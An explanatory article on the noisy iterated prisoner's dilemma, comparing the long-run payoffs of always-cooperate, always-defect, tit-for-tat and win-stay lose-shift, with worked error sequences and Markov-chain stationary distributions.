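# Long-run payoffs of AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift when moves can go wrong in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

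## What do the four strategies do, and what counts as an error?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker gave the game its name and its story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the iterated game, the same two players play repeated rounds and can respond to earlier moves. A player who defects now may therefore earn less later, so cooperating can earn a player more overall.

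Much of the work on the iterated game compares four simple strategies. Always cooperate (AllC) and always defect (AllD) ignore what the other player does. Tit-for-tat (TFT) starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) repeats its last move if that brought a high payoff and switches if it brought a low one. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, chose these four because they represent basic types of behavior in the repeated game. How the strategies compare depends a great deal on whether players make mistakes. Two TFT players who make no mistakes cooperate forever, but even a small chance of error greatly lowers their long-run payoffs, while two WSLS players lose very little.

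### The game and its payoffs

A round can end in CC, CD, DC or DD, where the first letter is the move of the player under discussion (the focal player). One player's CD is therefore the other's DC. The focal player earns R (the reward) after CC, S (the sucker's payoff) after CD, T (the temptation) after DC and P (the punishment) after DD. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

That chain contains three conditions. Because T > R, defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Because P > S, the same is true against a defector. Because R > P, both players do better when they both cooperate than when they both defect. Without this last condition, the players would lose nothing by both defecting, and there would be no dilemma.

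The iterated game also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. If T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, then T > R > P > S holds, but players who alternate between CD and DC average 3.5 each per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

In a game with errors, the condition 2R > T + S also ensures that an occasional accidental defection between cooperators lowers their joint payoff, so calling it an error makes sense. T = 7 breaks this condition. Two players who always meant to cooperate, but who each slipped independently one time in six, would then average about 3.08 a round, more than two players who never slipped.

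Two sets of payoffs will serve throughout.

| Outcome for the focal player | Payoff | Axelrod's payoffs | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | R | 3 | b − c |
| CD | S | 0 | −c |
| DC | T | 5 | b |
| DD | P | 1 | 0 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the first set in the computer tournaments that made the iterated game famous. In the donation game, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, with b > c > 0. Both conditions then hold, because b > b − c > 0 > −c and 2(b − c) > b − c = T + S.

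In the donation game, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains c whatever the other player does, and comparisons between strategies depend only on the ratio b/c. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. No choice of b and c reproduces these payoffs, even after rescaling, so a result for the donation game may not hold for them.

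### The strategies as rules for the next move

All four strategies are "memory-one", meaning that their intended moves depend at most on the outcome of the last round. A list of four intended moves, one for each possible outcome, describes each strategy.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | C | C | C | C |
| AllD | D | D | D | D |
| TFT | C | D | C | D |
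| WSLS | C | D | D | C |

With two possible moves after each of four outcomes there are sixteen such lists, and these are four of them.

The literature describes WSLS in two ways that sound quite different. In one wording the player repeats the last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S. In the other the player cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the last round. The wordings agree, as one can check case by case:

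- After CC the player earned R, a win, and stays with C. The moves matched.
- After DD the player earned P, a loss, and shifts from D to C. The moves matched here too.
- After CD the player earned S, a loss, and shifts from C to D. The moves differed.
- After DC the player earned T, a win, and stays with D. The moves differed.

Imhof and colleagues describe the line between winning and losing as an aspiration level somewhere between P and R. Since T > R > P > S, any level in that range makes T and R wins and P and S losses. A WSLS player needs to know only its own last move and payoff, so it doesn't have to observe the other player's move.

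The TFT and WSLS rows of the table are identical in the CC and CD columns, so a player who has just cooperated copies the other player's last move under either strategy. The strategies differ only after the player's own defection. A TFT player still copies the other player's move, whereas a WSLS player does the opposite, defecting again if the other player cooperated and cooperating if both defected. Every difference between the two strategies' payoffs comes from the DC and DD columns.

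### What counts as an error

An implementation error, or "trembling hand", occurs when a player intends one move but makes the other. Each player errs with probability ε in every round, independently of the other player.

If two TFT players both cooperated in the last round, both intend to cooperate in this one. With ε = 0.01, the chance that both succeed is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Each player has a 0.99% chance of being the only one to defect by accident, and there is a 0.01% chance that both do. If only the first player slips, the first earns 5 and the second earns 0 under Axelrod's payoffs, instead of 3 each. Both players see the defection, and TFT treats it the same as a deliberate one.

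"The last move" in the table therefore means the move a player actually made, even if the player intended a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Robert Sugden on a different setup, in which players know when they have made an error and can atone for it by cooperating more than usual afterwards. The four strategies here don't keep track of errors, so a player who made one responds to the outcome by the same rule as before.

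An error can turn an intended cooperation into a defection, or an intended defection into a cooperation. An AllD player will therefore sometimes cooperate by accident, which gives the other player a better payoff than intended. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of players who act on one another's reputations, includes only the first kind of error. There, a player who intends to cooperate may fail to, for instance because they lack the resources to help.

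A second kind of mistake is misreading the other player's move. The other player moves as intended, but the two players then have different records of the round.

Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat a player who follows a fixed rule but makes implementation errors as equivalent to one who chooses moves at random with set probabilities and carries them out without error. At ε = 0.01, a TFT player cooperates with probability 0.99 after CC, 0.01 after CD, 0.99 after DC and 0.01 after DD. For WSLS the probabilities are 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. As ε rises to 0.5, every strategy's cooperation probabilities move to one half, and the four strategies become indistinguishable.

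### The long-run payoff

If the game never ends and payoffs are positive, every total payoff is infinite, so totals can't be used to compare strategies. Strategies are usually compared by their long-run payoff instead, which is the value that a player's average payoff over the first n rounds approaches as n grows without limit.

One can also get there by counting outcomes. Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the long-run shares of rounds that end in each way; together they make up the stationary distribution. The focal player's long-run payoff is then

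v(CC)·R + v(CD)·S + v(DC)·T + v(DD)·P.

The four shares depend on the two strategies and on ε but not on the payoffs, because the strategies respond only to which of the four outcomes occurred. The same shares therefore apply to Axelrod's payoffs, the donation game and any other prisoner's dilemma.

Without errors, the long-run payoff can depend on the first move. Two TFT players who both open with cooperation each earn R in every round. If both open with defection, they keep copying each other's defection and each earn P in every round. With Axelrod's payoffs, R is 3 and P is 1.

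Any ε above 0 removes this dependence. Suppose the same pair of strategies plays two separate matches, one starting from CC and the other from DD. In any round, each player makes either move with probability at least ε, since a slip can always produce the unintended one. Each of the four outcomes therefore has a probability of at least ε² in every round, whatever came before. This means the two matches have at least an ε² chance of reaching the same outcome in any given round, so eventually they will. From then on, both matches have the same probabilities for all future outcomes, because memory-one strategies depend only on the last round. The finite number of rounds before that point doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds.

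This is why Kim and colleagues leave the opening move out of their description of a strategy, and why TFT's rule of starting with cooperation does not affect the long-run payoffs. The opening move can still matter a good deal in a match of fifty or two hundred rounds when errors are rare.

### Where the strategies come from

TFT became famous in a setting without errors. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported on a tournament in which computer programs played the iterated game against one another. Most of the entrants were experts in game theory. Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT, which beat a field of 14 entries. Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 entries, whose designers knew the results of the first, and TFT won again.

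The program code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got it working again and ran the full tournament 25,000 times without errors in the moves. TFT won about 63% of the runs, with an average score of 2.88 a round, just below the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would earn. A more elaborate relative of TFT by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. TFT was therefore the most likely winner in Axelrod's field, but another program could easily have won. The field also suited TFT. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants, knowing the results of the first tournament, wrote programs that would cooperate well with TFT or resemble it.

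Rapoport and Albert Chammah identified WSLS before these tournaments, early in the history of game theory, and called it "simpleton". In 1989 Kraines and Kraines included it in a family of learning rules that they named Pavlov. A Pavlov player adjusts its probability of cooperating in steps of 1/n according to the last payoff, so it learns more slowly when n is large. When n = 1, a single payoff settles the next move, and the rule is WSLS. Kraines and Kraines agreed that "simpleton" was a fair name for this fastest learner and preferred n = 3 or n = 4. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (1993) they also observed that TFT does poorly against its own clone in a noisy environment.

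Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, compared the simpleton with TFT in simulated populations where no player could follow a rule perfectly. They attributed the simpleton's "unexpected success" to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators. Their name for the rule, win-stay lose-shift, is now as common as Pavlov. Some authors also call it "perfect TFT" because, for typical payoffs, two players who follow it are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that after any history of play, even one with mistakes, neither could gain by abandoning the rule. The same is not generally true of TFT.

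## What happens after a single mistake?

Suppose two players have been cooperating. In round 1, player 2 means to cooperate but defects by mistake, and neither player makes another error for a while. The strategies determine every move until the next error, so we can work out the consequences by hand. In the tables below, an asterisk marks the mistaken move, and each outcome lists player 1's move first.

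### Two TFT players

| Round | Player 1 (TFT) | Player 2 (TFT) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | CC |
| 1 | C | D* | CD |
| 2 | D | C | DC |
| 3 | C | D | CD |
| 4 | D | C | DC |

In round 2, player 1 copies player 2's defection from round 1, while player 2 copies player 1's cooperation. They swap roles in round 3 and keep swapping every round. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call this a "long vendetta", although only one player defects in each round.

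With Axelrod's payoffs, each player now alternates between earning 0 and 5, which averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. The pair loses only a sixth of its payoff, but errors keep happening, and the next one can lower the payoff further.

Suppose player 1 is about to defect and player 2 is about to cooperate. If player 1 cooperates by mistake, both players cooperate, and they return to steady cooperation by copying each other. If player 2 defects by mistake, both defect, and they keep copying each other's defections until another error. The two mistakes are equally likely, so a second error is as likely to produce steady defection as steady cooperation.

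*Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) describes a later simulation in which Axelrod gave players a 1% chance of misreading the other's move. TFT still did best, and Axelrod explained that "it could often end the echo with another misperception". Between two TFT players, though, an error that ends this echo of alternating defections is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

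A TFT pair therefore moves among three patterns: steady CC, alternation between CD and DC, and steady DD. We can find how much time it spends in each by comparing how often it moves between them, ignoring for now the rare rounds in which both players make a mistake.

- From steady CC, a slip by either player starts the alternation. This happens at a rate of about 2ε per round.
- From the alternation, only a slip by the player who is about to defect restores CC. This happens at a rate of about ε.

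Over a long match, the pair must leave CC about as often as it returns. In any given round, a pair in CC is twice as likely to leave it as an alternating pair is to return to it, so the pair must spend twice as many rounds alternating as in steady CC. The same reasoning applies to DD, which a slip by either player also turns into alternation. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds in CC, half alternating and a quarter in DD. Alternation divides evenly between CD and DC, so each of the four outcomes takes up a quarter of the rounds.

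Romero gives the same shares for every ε above 0. The errors in that example are misread moves, but this makes no difference for TFT, because a player who mistakes a cooperation for a defection defects next, just like one who means to cooperate but makes the wrong move. Rounds in which both players make an error don't change the shares either, because they turn an intended CC into DD as often as an intended DD into CC, and when the players are alternating between CD and DC, they only reverse the order.

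The error rate determines how long each pattern lasts. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) gives the probability of moving from any outcome to any other for a TFT pair. The chance of staying in CC for another round is (1 − ε)², so a spell of cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average when ε = 0.01. Spells of alternation and of mutual defection last about as long. If errors were ten times rarer, all three would last about ten times longer, and the share of rounds spent in each would be the same. In a long enough match, two TFT players earn what they would have earned by choosing each move with a coin toss, as Hauert and Stenull (2002) point out in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

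### Two WSLS players

| Round | Player 1 (WSLS) | Player 2 (WSLS) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | CC |
| 1 | C | D* | CD |
| 2 | D | D | DD |
| 3 | C | C | CC |

Player 2 defects by mistake in round 1 and earns T, which counts as a win, so player 2 defects again in round 2. Player 1 earns S in round 1, which counts as a loss, and shifts to defection. Both therefore earn P in round 2, which counts as a loss, and both shift to cooperation in round 3.

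Imhof and colleagues describe round 2 as a single round of punishment. It is an odd punishment, because player 2 is repeating a move that earned a high payoff rather than accepting a penalty or making amends. The trouble ends because mutual defection puts both players in the same position, so they make the same move next.

Further errors do little harm. If one player cooperates by mistake in round 2, the outcome is CD or DC again, which delays recovery by one round. If both players make a mistake at once during steady cooperation, the outcome is DD, and they cooperate again in the next round. Whatever happened before, the second of two consecutive rounds without errors is always CC.

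### TFT against WSLS

A natural guess is that WSLS, which recovers so well with a copy of itself, would also recover against TFT. It doesn't.

| Round | Player 1 (TFT) | Player 2 (WSLS) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | CC |
| 1 | C | D* | CD |
| 2 | D | D | DD |
| 3 | D | C | DC |
| 4 | C | D | CD |

If a WSLS player defects by mistake against a TFT player in round 1, the first two rounds go as they do between two WSLS players. In round 3 the WSLS player shifts back to cooperation, but the TFT player copies the defection of round 2. The WSLS player earns S and shifts to defection again, while the TFT player copies the cooperation of round 3. Round 4 therefore repeats round 1, and the pair cycles through CD, DD and DC (TFT's move first) until another error. If the TFT player makes the original mistake, the pair enters the same cycle at DC.

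With Axelrod's payoffs, each player earns 0, 1 and 5 over the three rounds of the cycle, an average of 2 a round. This is less than two TFT players earn when they are alternating.

The players get out only if the right kind of error happens at the right time. This table shows what happens after a single error, depending on the moves the players were about to make.

| Intended outcome (TFT's move first) | If the TFT player slips | If the WSLS player slips |
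|---|---|---|
| DD | CD | DC |
| DC | CC | DD |
| CD | DD | CC |

Two of the six slips restore cooperation, and the other four move the players to a different point in the cycle. When the pair is in steady CC, any slip puts it into the cycle. The pair therefore leaves cooperation at a rate of about 2ε per round and returns at about 2ε/3. For departures and returns to balance, it must spend three times as many rounds in the cycle as in CC. This means the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in CC and a quarter in each of the cycle's three outcomes.

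Counting double slips doesn't change this. If both players slip during steady cooperation, they land on DD, which is also in the cycle, and if both slip when they were about to defect, they land on CC. The exact rate of leaving CC is 2ε − ε², and the rate of returning is a third of that. At ε = 0.01, a spell of cooperation lasts about 50 rounds and a spell in the cycle about 150.

In the long run, TFT against WSLS spends the same share of rounds in each of the four outcomes as TFT against TFT, though the sequence of moves is different. Both pairs therefore earn an average of (T + R + P + S)/4 per player per round.

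Bladon, Galla and McKane (2018), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, describe how two TFT players fall into alternation after a mistake, then write that WSLS "does not become locked in such cycles when playing against TFT or WSLS". This is right for WSLS against WSLS but wrong for WSLS against TFT, where the players get just as stuck, though in a three-round cycle rather than a two-round alternation. The payoff matrix in the same paper, which comes from Imhof and colleagues, also contradicts the sentence. Its entry for TFT against WSLS is (T + R + P + S)/4, the same as for TFT against TFT. With the paper's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0.1), that is 2.275, whereas a pair that corrected its mistakes would earn close to 3. The calculations use the correct matrix, so the error is only in the description. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat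 remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, more carefully say that WSLS corrects mistakes quickly when it plays against another WSLS player.

### Against unconditional players

An AllC player never retaliates, and WSLS and TFT respond to that very differently. The table shows the outcomes against AllC, now with the WSLS or TFT player's move listed first.

| Round | WSLS slips | AllC slips against WSLS | TFT slips | AllC slips against TFT |
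|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D*C | CD* | D*C | CD* |
| 2 | DC | DC | CC | DC |
| 3 | DC | DC | CC | CC |
| 4 | DC | DC | CC | CC |

If a TFT player defects by accident against an AllC player, it copies AllC's cooperation in the next round, and both cooperate again. If the AllC player defects by accident, the TFT player defects once in return, and then both cooperate.

A WSLS player who defects by accident against an AllC player earns T and so defects again. The AllC player keeps cooperating, so every later defection also earns T. If the AllC player makes the mistake, the WSLS player earns S, switches to defection, earns T and keeps defecting. In both cases, the WSLS player exploits the AllC player for many rounds after a single mistake.

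Another mistake by either player ends the exploitation. If the WSLS player cooperates by mistake, the outcome is CC, which also counts as a win, so the cooperation continues. If the AllC player defects by mistake, the outcome is DD, and the WSLS player shifts back to cooperation. Since a mistake by either player also starts the exploitation, the pair spends half its rounds in CC and half in DC. El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013) worked out the limiting shares for all sixteen deterministic memory-one rules in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* and found the same even split.

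No strategy sustains mutual cooperation with AllD, so a mistake has none to disrupt. A TFT player and an AllD player settle into DD. If the AllD player cooperates by accident, the TFT player cooperates once in return, and then both go back to defecting. A WSLS player and an AllD player alternate between CD and DD even without errors, because the WSLS player treats mutual defection as a loss and switches to cooperation, then earns S and switches back. They return to this pattern within a round or two of any mistake.

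### Why some mistakes disappear and others don't

Any two of these strategies define a rule that turns the outcome of one round into the intended outcome of the next. The full rules are below, with the first-named strategy's move first.

| This round | TFT–TFT | TFT–WSLS | WSLS–WSLS | WSLS–AllC | TFT–AllC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| CD | DC | DD | DD | DC | DC |
| DC | CD | CD | DD | DC | CC |
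| DD | DD | DC | CC | CC | DC |

In the TFT–TFT and TFT–WSLS columns, every outcome appears exactly once, so different outcomes this round lead to different outcomes next round. Suppose two matches between the same strategies are identical until a mistake happens in one of them. Their outcomes will differ in that round and in every later round, unless another mistake brings them back together.

In the WSLS–WSLS column, CD and DC both lead to DD, and CC and DD both lead to CC. A match with a mistake therefore reaches the same outcome as a match without one within two rounds, and the two are identical from then on.

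This also explains why the equal quarters for TFT–TFT and TFT–WSLS are exact at every error rate. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a one-quarter chance in this round. Each leads the players to intend a different outcome next, so each intended outcome also has a one-quarter chance. Slips then turn some intended outcomes into others, but each player slips with the same probability whatever the intention, so slips add as much to each outcome's chance as they take away. The chances therefore stay at a quarter each from round to round, which makes them a stationary distribution, and with ε above 0 there is only one. El Seidy and colleagues also found that the first correction for small error rates is zero for both pairs.

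A mistake disappears only if all four outcomes eventually lead to the same outcome, as they do for WSLS–WSLS and TFT–AllC. In the WSLS–AllC column, the outcomes merge only in pairs: CC and DD lead to CC, while CD and DC lead to DC. After a single mistake, the match therefore never returns to the course it would otherwise have taken.

The strategy Grim cooperates after CC and defects after anything else. When two Grim players meet, CD, DC and DD all lead to DD. A single slip therefore ends cooperation, which resumes only if both players slip in the same round. If errors are rare, the pair spends almost all of its time defecting.

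One can go a step further and ask which rules could do what WSLS does. Take any memory-one rule without randomness that cooperates after CC. Suppose two players use it and one of them slips. If the rule is to meet a defection with a defection, it must prescribe D after CD. That leaves two possibilities for the player who slipped:

- The rule prescribes C after DC. The next outcome is then the mirror image of the last one, the same rule reverses it again, and the players alternate forever as TFT players do.
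- The rule prescribes D after DC. Both players now defect, and they get back to cooperation only if the rule prescribes C after DD.

The rule C, D, D, C is WSLS, the only rule of this kind that both retaliates against a defection and recovers from a mistake when playing a copy of itself. Romero reaches a similar conclusion by asking what self-interested players would choose. Among strategies with at most two internal states, in a game where players sometimes misread moves, WSLS is essentially the only equilibrium that leads to cooperation.

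### What one mistake costs

After a single mistake, two WSLS players go through one round of CD or DC and one round of DD before returning to mutual cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the losses are as follows.

| Round | Outcome | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Joint loss compared with CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 2 slips) | CD | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | DD | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | CC | 3 | 3 | 0 |

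Two WSLS players together lose 1 point in the round of the mistake and 4 in the round of mutual defection that follows, then return to cooperation. Two TFT players avoid mutual defection but lose 1 point in every round of their alternation. Both pairs have lost 5 points after five rounds, and the TFT pair is worse off from the sixth round on. At ε = 0.01, its alternation lasts about 50 rounds on average. In the donation game, the WSLS pair loses b − c and then 2(b − c), while the TFT pair loses b − c each round and has lost more by the fourth round.

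Between two WSLS players, Player 1 bears the whole loss from Player 2's slip under Axelrod's payoffs, earning 1 over the two rounds instead of 6. Player 2 earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. In general, the player who slips loses 2R − T − P, which is zero for Axelrod's payoffs and b − 2c in the donation game. If b is less than 2c, the slip is profitable, so a player would have reason to make it on purpose.

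Players who remember more than the last round can lose fewer points after a mistake. Hauert and Stenull evolved strategies, which they call Adaptors, that keep a running score of past outcomes. When one of two Adaptors suited to short matches defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next round while the other defects, and then both cooperate. The pair never reaches mutual defection, so with Axelrod's payoffs it would lose 2 points instead of the 5 that two WSLS players would lose. But several errors in quick succession can leave two Adaptors in lasting mutual defection, which cannot happen to two WSLS players.

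The effect of one mistake is nearly enough to work out the long-run payoff of a WSLS pair. When errors are rare, mistakes seldom overlap, and the two players together make about 2ε of them per round. Each mistake replaces two rounds of CC with one round of CD or DC and one of DD. The share of CC therefore falls by about 4ε, while CD and DC rise by about ε each and DD rises by about 2ε. El Seidy and colleagues list the same corrections for this pair. Each player therefore earns about R − ε(4R − T − S − 2P) per round, which matches the entry in Imhof and colleagues' matrix. With Axelrod's payoffs that is 3 − 5ε, or about 2.95 when each player errs once in a hundred moves.

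## How are the long-run payoffs calculated?

Comparing how often mistakes move a pair into and out of cooperation works well when errors are rare. We can get payoffs that are exact at every error rate by treating a match between two memory-one strategies as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The states are CC, CD, DC and DD.

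### From strategies to payoffs in four steps

**Add the errors to the strategies.** Let p be the probability that a player intends to cooperate after a given outcome. For the four strategies here, p is always 1 or 0. The player actually cooperates if an intended cooperation succeeds or an intended defection goes wrong, so the probability of cooperating is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

This turns every 1 into 1 − ε and every 0 into ε. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, write the same rule as (1 − 2ε)p + ε, or *up* + ε with *u* = 1 − 2ε.

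We build the **transition matrix** from the focal player's probabilities, p′, and the other player's, q′. This table shows which of them apply after each outcome.

| This round | Chance that the focal player cooperates next | Chance that the other player cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p′(CC) | q′(CC) |
| CD | p′(CD) | q′(DC) |
| DC | p′(DC) | q′(CD) |
| DD | p′(DD) | q′(DD) |

The letters swap for q′ in the two middle rows because the focal player's CD is the other player's DC.

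The players slip independently, so we can multiply the probabilities of their moves. If the first player cooperates with probability f after a given outcome and the second with probability g, the next round ends in CC with probability fg, in CD with f(1 − g), in DC with (1 − f)g and in DD with (1 − f)(1 − g). These four numbers form that outcome's row of the matrix.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses this layout, with the present outcome in the rows. Kim and colleagues put the present outcome in the columns. Both layouts give the same answers, but anyone who copies a matrix into a program needs to know the matrix's layout.

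We solve for the stationary distribution, the four shares that add up to 1 and that the matrix leaves unchanged. v(CC) must therefore equal the sum of all four shares, each multiplied by its entry in the matrix's first column, which holds the chances of CC in the next round. The other three columns give similar equations.

With errors, there is only one solution. Kim and colleagues derive this from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a general result about matrices with positive entries, which applies whenever ε is strictly between 0 and 1.

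The focal player's long-run payoff is the sum of their payoffs for each outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's share. Swapping S and T in this sum gives the other player's payoff.

Take TFT against AllC at ε = 0.1, with TFT as the focal player. TFT cooperates with probability 0.9 if AllC cooperated in the last round and 0.1 if it didn't. AllC always cooperates with probability 0.9. The matrix is:

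| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC or DC | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CD or DD | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

AllC cooperates in 90% of rounds, so CC and DC together make up 0.9 of rounds, and CD and DD make up the other 0.1. The share of CC is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.738. The same calculation for the other columns gives 0.082 for CD, 0.162 for DC and 0.018 for DD. With Axelrod's payoffs, TFT earns 3 × 0.738 + 5 × 0.162 + 1 × 0.018 = 3.042 a round, and AllC earns 2.642.

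### How often each strategy cooperates

A computer can repeat these steps for every pair of strategies, but for these four we can also find the answers by hand, which is easier if we count slips.

AllC cooperates unless it slips. TFT's move against AllC depends on whether AllC slipped in the previous round and whether TFT slips in this one. If neither slips, TFT cooperates. If both slip, AllC's defection would make TFT defect, but TFT's own slip turns that move into cooperation. If only one slips, TFT defects.

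If each of k moves can slip independently with probability ε, the chance of an even number of slips is (1 + uᵏ)/2, where u = 1 − 2ε. For one move, this is 1 − ε, the chance of no slip. Each further move swaps even and odd with probability ε, which multiplies the difference between their chances by u.

TFT's cooperation rate against AllC is therefore (1 + u²)/2, or 1 − 2ε + 2ε². Against AllD, TFT cooperates when exactly one of the same two slips occurs, so its cooperation rate is (1 − u²)/2, or 2ε(1 − ε).

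For two WSLS players, three slips matter. Both players cooperate after matching moves and defect after differing ones, so they always intend the same move as each other. Their moves in the last round therefore matched if neither or both of them slipped. In that case, a WSLS player cooperates now if it doesn't slip. If exactly one of them slipped in the last round, it intends to defect and cooperates only if it slips. Either way, it cooperates when the total number of slips is even, so its cooperation rate is

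(1 + u³)/2 = 1 − 3ε + 6ε² − 4ε³.

Against AllC and AllD, WSLS cooperates exactly half the time in the long run. Suppose it has a one-half chance of cooperating in this round. AllC and AllD ignore what WSLS does, so WSLS has a one-half chance of matching their move, whichever it is, and therefore of intending to cooperate in the next round. Slips turn as many cooperations into defections as the reverse, so the chance of cooperating stays at one half. This is the long-run rate because there is only one stationary distribution. The same argument works against any player who cooperates with a fixed probability regardless of earlier moves.

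TFT–TFT and TFT–WSLS pairs spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes at every error rate, so each player cooperates half the time.

This table gives the cooperation rate of the player on the left against each opponent.

| Player | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | (1 + u)/2 | (1 + u)/2 | (1 + u)/2 | (1 + u)/2 |
| AllD | (1 − u)/2 | (1 − u)/2 | (1 − u)/2 | (1 − u)/2 |
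| TFT | (1 + u²)/2 | (1 − u²)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| WSLS | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1 + u³)/2 |

### When two cooperation rates are enough

Suppose the focal player cooperates at rate x and the other player at rate y. If their moves in the same round are independent, both cooperate in a fraction xy of rounds. The fractions for CD, DC and DD are x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y), so x and y determine the payoff.

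This works for every pair here except two WSLS players:

- When one player uses AllC or AllD, that player's move depends only on its own slip in the present round. The other player's move depends on earlier rounds and a separate slip.
- When two TFT players meet, each one's move depends on the other's last move and its own new slip. If their moves were independent in the last round, they are independent in this one too.
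- When TFT meets WSLS, each outcome has a share of one quarter, which is 1/2 × 1/2.

The argument for two TFT players applies to any two "reactive" strategies, which respond only to the other player's last move. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) uses these products to calculate the payoffs of reactive strategies for general T, R, P and S.

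For reactive strategies, we can also find the cooperation rates without a four-by-four matrix. Suppose that, after allowing for errors, a player cooperates with probability q₁ after a defection and with a probability higher by r₁ after a cooperation. The other player has q₂ and r₂. The two cooperation rates then satisfy

x = q₁ + r₁y and y = q₂ + r₂x.

For two TFT players, q = ε and r = u. By symmetry, both players have the same rate x, so x = ε + ux, which gives x = ε/(1 − u) = 1/2.

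Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the donation-game payoff that follows from these equations:

[b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂).

AllC has q = 1 − ε and AllD has q = ε, both with r = 0. Putting these values and those for TFT into the formula gives the nine payoffs among the three strategies. WSLS isn't reactive, because it also responds to its own last move, so the formula doesn't cover it.

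### Two WSLS players

Two WSLS players' moves aren't independent, because both players respond to whether their last moves matched, so we have to calculate the four shares directly.

The players always intend the same move, so their moves differ only when exactly one of them slips. This happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε) in every round. By symmetry, CD and DC each occur in a fraction ε(1 − ε) of rounds in the long run.

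CC can come about in two ways. If the last moves matched, both players intend to cooperate, and both succeed with probability (1 − ε)². If the last moves differed, both intend to defect, and both slip with probability ε². The share of CC is therefore

v(CC) = [1 − 2ε(1 − ε)]·(1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε)·ε² = 1 − 4ε + 7ε² − 4ε³.

The remaining share, 2ε − 5ε² + 4ε³, is DD. Adding the shares of CC and CD gives 1 − 3ε + 6ε² − 4ε³, the cooperation rate we found by counting slips.

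When two WSLS players meet at ε = 0.01, each cooperates in 97.06% of rounds. If their moves were independent, both would cooperate in 94.21% of rounds. They actually both cooperate in 96.07%, because their defections often coincide. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player earns 2.951 a round, whereas assuming independence would give 2.970.

### The stationary distributions

The table gives the exact shares for every pair, with the first-named strategy's move first. Reversing the order of the strategies swaps CD and DC.

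| Pair | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC–AllC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| AllC–AllD | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| AllD–AllD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |
| TFT–AllC | (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) | ε(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) | 2ε(1 − ε)² | 2ε²(1 − ε) |
| TFT–AllD | 2ε²(1 − ε) | 2ε(1 − ε)² | ε(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) | (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) |
| TFT–TFT | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
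| TFT–WSLS | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| WSLS–AllC | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/2 | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/2 |
| WSLS–AllD | ε/2 | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/2 | (1 − ε)/2 |
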